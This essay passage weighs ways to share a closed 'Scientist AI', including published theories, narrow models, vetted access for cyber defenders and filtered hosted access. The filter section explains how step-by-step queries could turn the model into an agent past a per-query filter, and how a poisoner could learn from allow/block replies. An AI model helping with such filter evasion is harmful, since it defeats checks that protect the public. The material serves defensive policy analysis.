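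The records also give a rough idea of how often requests repeat, which determines how much a developer could answer in advance. Anthropic's January 2026 report found more than 3,000 kinds of work task, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. By February their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder. On the curve used earlier, in which the question at rank *r* is worth *r*⁻ˢ times as much as the top one, those shares correspond to an *s* of about 0.89 and 0.82. If individual questions followed the same curve, publishing answers to the top million of a billion questions would cover 41% of use at the higher *s* and 27% at the lower.

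Both figures are probably too high. A kind of task such as fixing computer code covers millions of different questions, so individual questions repeat much less than tasks do. People also use general assistants for work that a Scientist AI isn't meant to do, and their requests may repeat more or less than scientists' would.

### What scientists ask

Scientists' requests are a closer guide. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) report how those sessions compared with Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time.

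| Research task | Share of Claude sessions | Share of researchers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| Writing and communication | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Gathering data | 11.5% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 7.1% |

About two-thirds of the sessions were spent analysing data and writing, and a published theory cannot analyse a scientist's measurements or edit her draft. But scientists who could not query a Scientist AI could still use Claude for both tasks. They would lose only the Scientist AI's advantage over Claude, which might be small for editing and large for work on hypotheses.

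Few sessions were about hypotheses. In a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, 8% of sessions were about ideas. But when Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, they ranked ideas and hypotheses first in importance for research results. To explain the low use, Anthropic suggests that scientists may develop ideas in sessions that count as something else, prefer to think of their own, or consider current AI poor at generating them. If the last reason is the main one, a Scientist AI would get many more questions about hypotheses than Claude does.

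*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academics with free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Over two-thirds of the scientists had used ChatGPT for ideas, according to UA.News (*More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*). That is compatible with Anthropic's 4.2%, because someone who spends 4.2% of sessions on ideas has a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 26 sessions.

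The OpenAI study also found that scientists often ask the model what to investigate when they are exploring a subject, but once they are working on a particular question, they usually supply the idea and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. A list of published theories and open questions could help with exploring. Evaluating a scientist's own idea takes a tailored query, or a public model that can apply the published theories to it. After about a third of their requests, scientists also asked for clarification, checking or revision, which a publication cannot provide. They did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

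In OpenAI's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all chosen to join a programme offering free AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. Both companies were studying their own products, and OpenAI's report had not been peer-reviewed.

Current use also depends on what current models can do. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while laboratory scientists use Claude much less. Gathering data takes 28.6% of researchers' time. If AI made everything except data gathering instantaneous, research would go only 3.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.286). Amodei's tenfold increase therefore requires AI to speed up experiments too.

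Subjects with little physical work could gain more. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI, and would rise by up to 15 or 16 times if AI automated every step that isn't physical. These figures also depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. If they are roughly right, outsiders would lose the most from a closed Scientist AI in subjects where experiments don't limit research. But in those subjects, readers can also most easily give a published theory to a public model and have it work out the rest.

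### Free access for 100,000 researchers

OpenAI has published results from unreleased models while giving academics free access to weaker ones. It announced the free access in July 2026, offering it to 10,000 researchers that summer and planning to reach 100,000 through 2027. Researchers can invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total, and OpenAI does not train on their data by default. In August, when it published ten proofs from a model not yet available to outsiders, it described this programme as its way of giving mathematicians and scientists better tools.

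OpenAI's stated reason is that researchers know best which questions to pursue. It says its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". That is an argument against relying on published results alone, since the developer would then choose what to work on and publish.

One example suggests that a public model can help readers build on a closed model's result. Saha, Xu and Ye wrote one of the five papers that built on the unit-distance disproof, which came from an unreleased model. OpenAI reports that they used GPT-5.5 Pro, a released model, to work out a proof about certain geometry problems, apparently the one in that paper, and then checked and refined it themselves. Nobody knows how much faster they would have been with the unreleased model.

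### The three uses together

Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to be used for research in general, for guardrails, and for research on how to build advanced AI safely. The overall share of value that publication retains is the average of its shares for these three uses, weighted by how much each use contributes to the value of hosted access. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Each row assumes that publication retains none of the guardrail value and an equal share of the value of each kind of research.

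| Weight of science | Weight of guardrails | Weight of safety research | Research value retained | Overall retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 49% |
| 85% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 66.5% |
| 25% | 70% | 5% | 50% | 15% |

Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give an overall share of 0.6 × 50% + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 50% = 35%. Someone who shares Amodei's view might prefer weights of 90%, 5% and 5%, which give 66.5% if publication retains 70% of the research value. The split between science and safety research doesn't affect the overall share as long as publication retains the same share of both.

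In the first four rows, the result depends most on the share of research value that publication retains. Starting from the 35% case, raising that share from 50% to 70% adds 14 points, while cutting the weight of guardrails from 30% to 5% adds 12.5. The retained share is also more uncertain on the available evidence, with estimates ranging from 29% for chess grandmasters to nearly 100% for doctors looking up a single change in AlphaMissense's table. With the 60%, 30% and 10% weights, that range gives an overall share between 20% and almost 70%.

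The weight given to guardrails matters more in the last row, which fits a world where agents do most of the valuable work and need a Scientist AI to check them. Even if publication kept all of the research value in that row, it would deliver only 30% of the total value. We cannot estimate the guardrail weight from usage records, because nobody has yet sold a Scientist AI as a guardrail. Much of a guardrail's value may also come from preventing a rare disaster, and years of ordinary use might never reveal that value.

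The assumption that publication retains none of the guardrail value is also pessimistic. If outsiders could use public models and the published theories to build guardrails that recovered a fifth of that value, the 35% would rise to 41% and the 15% to 29%.

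## Arrangements between publishing theories and opening the model

A developer that keeps a Scientist AI closed could still publish simulators alongside the AI's theories, answer questions on request, or let some people query the model. Each option would recover some of the value lost by publishing only theories, but would also add some risk of misuse.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should ask how to structure access to a model, whereas debates about publishing AI research usually concern which information to share. A model is a file that people can copy, but a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and keeps users from modifying or rebuilding it.

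In Shevlane's terms, a theories-only release is selective disclosure, which he thinks works for plain facts but poorly for know-how. There is no "sweet spot" at which readers know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot. A developer also cannot take information back, and recipients can pass it on.

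The objection that published theories can be misused is strong where the same theory has both helpful and harmful uses. A theory of how a toxin enters cells helps people design both antidotes and poisons. The objection is weak in soil science, where theories have few harmful uses. A developer can therefore choose which subjects to publish on, but it has no control over how readers use the published theories.

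Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an interface to users it had approved. Hosted access is now common, and in 2026 developers reserve some models for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Shevlane also proposed a shared hub where experts would set the terms of access to many developers' models. In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI still run separate programmes with their own rules.

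| Arrangement | Answers unforeseen questions | Users keep their data to themselves | Developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories with simulators or methods | Some | Yes | No |
| Precomputed answers | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow model with published weights | In its subject | Yes | No |
| Questions run in-house | Those it selects | No | Yes |
| Access for vetted users | For those admitted | No | Yes |
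| Hosted access with filters | Unless the filter refuses | No | Yes |

The last two columns have opposite entries because users keep their data private only when they have something they can run or read on their own premises, and the developer cannot recall it once they have it.

### Simulators and worked methods

A simulator runs a theory forward, from causes the reader sets to their effects. To infer a cause from what she has observed, the reader can simulate many cases, keep those that match her observations, and count how often the suspected cause is present. Suppose she knows ten yes-or-no facts, each of which independently matches half the simulated cases. About one case in 1,024 will match all ten, so collecting 1,000 matches takes about a million runs, or 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second per run. With 30 such facts, it would take 34 years. A simulator therefore makes up for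 much of the missing inference machine when the reader knows only a few facts about her case.

Worked methods help by showing readers how to apply a general idea. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports Anthropic's argument that hunting for individual software flaws never guarantees security, and that defenders should instead reduce the amount of code that strangers can reach. That principle also covers flaws nobody has found yet, so it is closer to a theory than a list of bugs is.

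Anthropic used Claude to apply the principle to 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the server allowed it. The maintainers' fix put about a fifth of the code out of strangers' reach. Anthropic also turned its method into reusable instructions for Claude, so others can apply the principle to their own software.

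An attacker could use the same method to look for weak points. A simulator carries a similar risk because nobody checks what its users ask. It also provides training cases that a well-funded reader could use to rebuild the inference machine.

### Answers published in advance

Precomputed answers, such as AlphaMissense's table, suit people who have private data and a question the developer can foresee. In an emergency, a developer can also publish a few answers quickly. Shevlane notes that DeepMind first gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the COVID-19 virus without building an interface for querying the model.

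Some answers are dangerous only until somebody acts on them. Software companies, for example, usually wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, so that users can install a fix first. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger that makes such delays easier to check. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that it matches.

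A Scientist AI's developer could register a theory this way, give hospitals or engineers time to prepare, and then publish it. The hash would also show that the developer had the theory by a certain date, which might help settle disputes over credit like the one about the Navier–Stokes proof. But readers who need the theory can't use the entry until the details are published.

### Narrow models

Bengio and colleagues point out that most research stays within one domain, where a specialised model might be enough. For subjects that need broader ability, they suggest distillation, which here means using a general Scientist AI to train narrow ones. In soil science, for example, the developer would ask the general model many soil questions and train a smaller network to give the same probabilities. The smaller network could inherit some of the general model's skill with unfamiliar cases while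 knowing only the relevant science.

If the developer published the weights of a model limited to one subject, users could again ask questions in that subject tailored to their own cases. A hospital, for example, could run the model on patient records without sending them anywhere. But the developer could not recall the weights, and users could retrain the model or strip out its safety features. Limiting the model to one subject also wouldn't keep out all knowledge of others, because a model that predicts how the body handles drugs has to include knowledge of what makes a molecule poisonous.

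Narrowing by subject should still work better than narrowing by size. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only smaller versions of GPT-2 because it thought they would write less convincing fake news, but Shevlane observes that they were worse at everything else too.

Most scientific models, including AlphaFold, are narrow, but their developers did not distil them from a general reasoner, so OpenAI's cybersecurity models give a better idea of how much skill a specialised version keeps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a cyber skills test and the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Cyber beats its flagship Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. So specialisation need not reduce performance. However, these models may still have all the general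 models' knowledge, and OpenAI restricts them because the skill they specialise in is the dangerous one.

Narrow models cannot replace the lost guardrail. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and a soil model could not evaluate a general agent's plans.

### Questions run in-house

Outsiders could also submit questions for the developer to run, as astronomers do with the James Webb Space Telescope. Anyone can propose an observation, panels of astronomers rank the proposals without seeing the names on them, and staff at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates the telescope, carry out the ones selected. For the third year of observations, the institute selected 253 of 1,931 proposals, about one in eight. Each successful team normally has the data to itself for twelve months before it becomes public, but data from the largest programmes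 is public immediately.

Laboratories that give researchers time on powerful X-ray beams have similar rules. They tend to accept a larger share of proposals, often between a third and a half. Publicly funded facilities generally charge nothing if researchers publish, while companies pay to keep their results secret.

A Scientist AI's developer could copy most of this arrangement. An outside panel would choose the questions, and the developer would check each question before running it and each answer before publishing it, so the arrangement would add little risk of misuse. Askers would get tailored answers and a few months of exclusive use of them, so they could write up their findings first. But the arrangement would be too slow for a doctor with a sick patient, who cannot wait for the next round, and for using the model as a guardrail on another AI, which requires immediate answers.

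Reviewers' time would limit how many questions this arrangement could handle. If 100 reviewers each cleared 20 questions a day, they would get through 500,000 in a working year. AlphaGenome's users send that many queries in half a day. The arrangement therefore suits a small number of valuable questions, which the public can then read alongside the theories.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes the closest existing service for an AI model. Maintainers of important projects apply to Anthropic, which scans their code with its strongest models. They can provide local facts that Anthropic lacks, such as which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. Unlike an astronomer's data, the reports go to the maintainers rather than the public, and nobody reviews them first.

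Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 worth reporting, 11 to be genuine duplicates and one to be wrong. Reports about curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, fared worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 published reports, of which curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, with nine still to assess. One project is a small sample, but Anthropic concedes that its reports can misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Even a strong model with the complete code can lack facts that only the software's users know.

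### Access for vetted users

In two releases in 2026, access was limited to users the developer had checked. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, so in April it gave access to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose code would be catastrophic to attack, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

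OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber abilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, according to Kovacs' *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026). Axios later reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Other approved defenders use the Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divides it into two tiers, Blue and the higher Red, which covers authorised research into attacks.

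Vetted access gives the people admitted nearly everything they would lose if the model were closed, including quick follow-up questions, but it gives nothing directly to anyone else. The risk grows with the number admitted. If each organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing its access or having it stolen, the chance of at least one case in a year is 2% with 200 organisations and practically certain with 200,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, so vetting cannot limit access to a few hundred organisations and also reach everyone who could use the model well.

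Access checks can also be light. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz interviewed Max Justicz, a startup founder and hobbyist security researcher who joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. Within two hours of his request, the model found a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but a criminal with a convincing licence might have kept it secret.

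### Whether fixes reached the public

The public can benefit from a model it has no access to if vetted users use the model to make software safer. This worked best where those users also maintained the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone who installed the new version got the fixes.

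Flaws that Anthropic found itself in other people's open-source software moved more slowly. Its counts for 2 November cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, found only 217 marked as fixed in the public ledger, 15 of them since September. Anthropic's dashboard also counts fixes the company knows about that have no public advisory, but neither source fully explains the gap. On either figure, most of the findings had not yet made anyone safer. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

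Who receives an answer can matter more than how strong the model behind it is. In its first three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Security product helped companies fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, public model. That is over three times the 629 fixes that followed seven months of reports to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier.

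OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its findings. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) lists totals for 25 October of 1,995 findings, 679 written fixes and 466 accepted fixes. The accepted fixes amount to 23% of findings, about twice Anthropic's share, but Anthropic's figure is a share of reports and the two programmes count differently. The security firm Trail of Bits checked more than 130 accepted changes and found that 21 had broken something else, though none had weakened a security protection.

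The most important fix was probably to PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that PHP's developers had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but could not work out how to exploit or repair it. A researcher using OpenAI's tools found a way to exploit it within two weeks. The repair took another two months and required major changes to PHP's engine. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so this success gives little evidence of what Astra's restricted abilities have added.

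Less evidence is available on GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest restricted model. The Vanguard USA, summarising another outlet, reports that the model's 948 findings in the Linux kernel had all been patched, but Fernholz describes them as "potential issues" for which OpenAI had prepared patches. Prepared patches protect users only after maintainers accept them and users install them.

### Hosted access with filters

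Giving everyone hosted access, with a filter that refuses dangerous requests, would restore most of the value lost by publishing only the theories. Users could ask about their own cases and use the model as a guardrail for their own agents. Hosted access would also carry risks that publishing theories mostly avoids. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and using other software to carry out each answer. The model is designed to keep no memory between queries, so a filter that checks one harmless-looking step at a time could fail to detect the plan unless the developer also kept logs.

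Filters let some harmful queries through and refuse some legitimate ones. Suppose users send a million queries a day, ten of them harmful, and the filter stops 99% of harmful queries while wrongly refusing 1% of the others. It would let one harmful query through every ten days and refuse about 10,000 legitimate ones every day, roughly 1,000 for each harmful query it stopped. A stricter filter would refuse even more. Axios reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates, and OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders a more permissive model.

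In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. A Scientist AI might filter requests better, since it would judge them with the same knowledge it uses to answer them. But Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot remove the risk.

For guardrails, the developer could offer a service that answers only "allow" or "block", which is all an agent's owner needs. Each reply reveals at most one bit, much less than a full explanation, but twenty replies can single out one option among about a million. A poisoner could submit recipes and learn from the refusals which ones would work. The developer would need to limit the number of queries and watch for users who submit many variations of one dangerous action.

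### Who decides

Under all of these arrangements, the developer decides whose questions get answered, because it chooses the subjects of the published tables and narrow models and who gets access. Anthropic's test of 100 million people affected is reasonable for software, but a similar test in medicine would put common diseases ahead of rare ones.

Shevlane accepts the worry about concentrated power but doubts that opening a model would solve it. Publishing weights lets everyone use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. He suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. Panels that allocate telescope time are a working example, because astronomers judge each other's proposals, though the operator still owns the telescope.

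Governments can also block access to a hosted model. In 2026 a US export control directive suspended all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, according to Anthropic, qualifying security teams could apply for a newer version, Mythos 5.1. A laboratory that relied on a hosted Scientist AI would have to stop work during such a suspension, while one that worked from published theories could continue.

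Users also have to show the developer their questions under every arrangement the developer can withdraw. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their use train its models, according to The Vanguard USA, but they still have to trust the company to honor the opt-out. For people who cannot take that risk, a narrow model with published weights is the best of the six options.

### A first stage or an end point

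For most subjects, publishing only the theories makes more sense as a first stage than as a permanent arrangement, because the protection from keeping a model closed fades while the loss to outsiders continues. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Others seem to be catching up, since VulnCheck counted 1,670 of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates in the ledger in November, up from two in September. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it first. If rivals will have a comparable Scientist AI within a year, its developer should use that year to prepare defences and then widen access.

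Some subjects need a different order. The developer can withdraw hosted access but not a published theory, so publishing first is riskier where the theory itself is dangerous. For pathogen design, vetted access for vaccine developers should come before any publication, and publication might never be wise. In soil science, the developer could publish the theories at once, then release a narrow model that anyone can run, and might never need to offer hosted access or open the general model.

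Publishing theories helps least with guardrails, so developers should not leave guardrails to the later stages. On the day a developer publishes its first theories, it could give vetted operators of AI agents access to a service that allows or blocks their agents' actions, while keeping every other use of the model closed.
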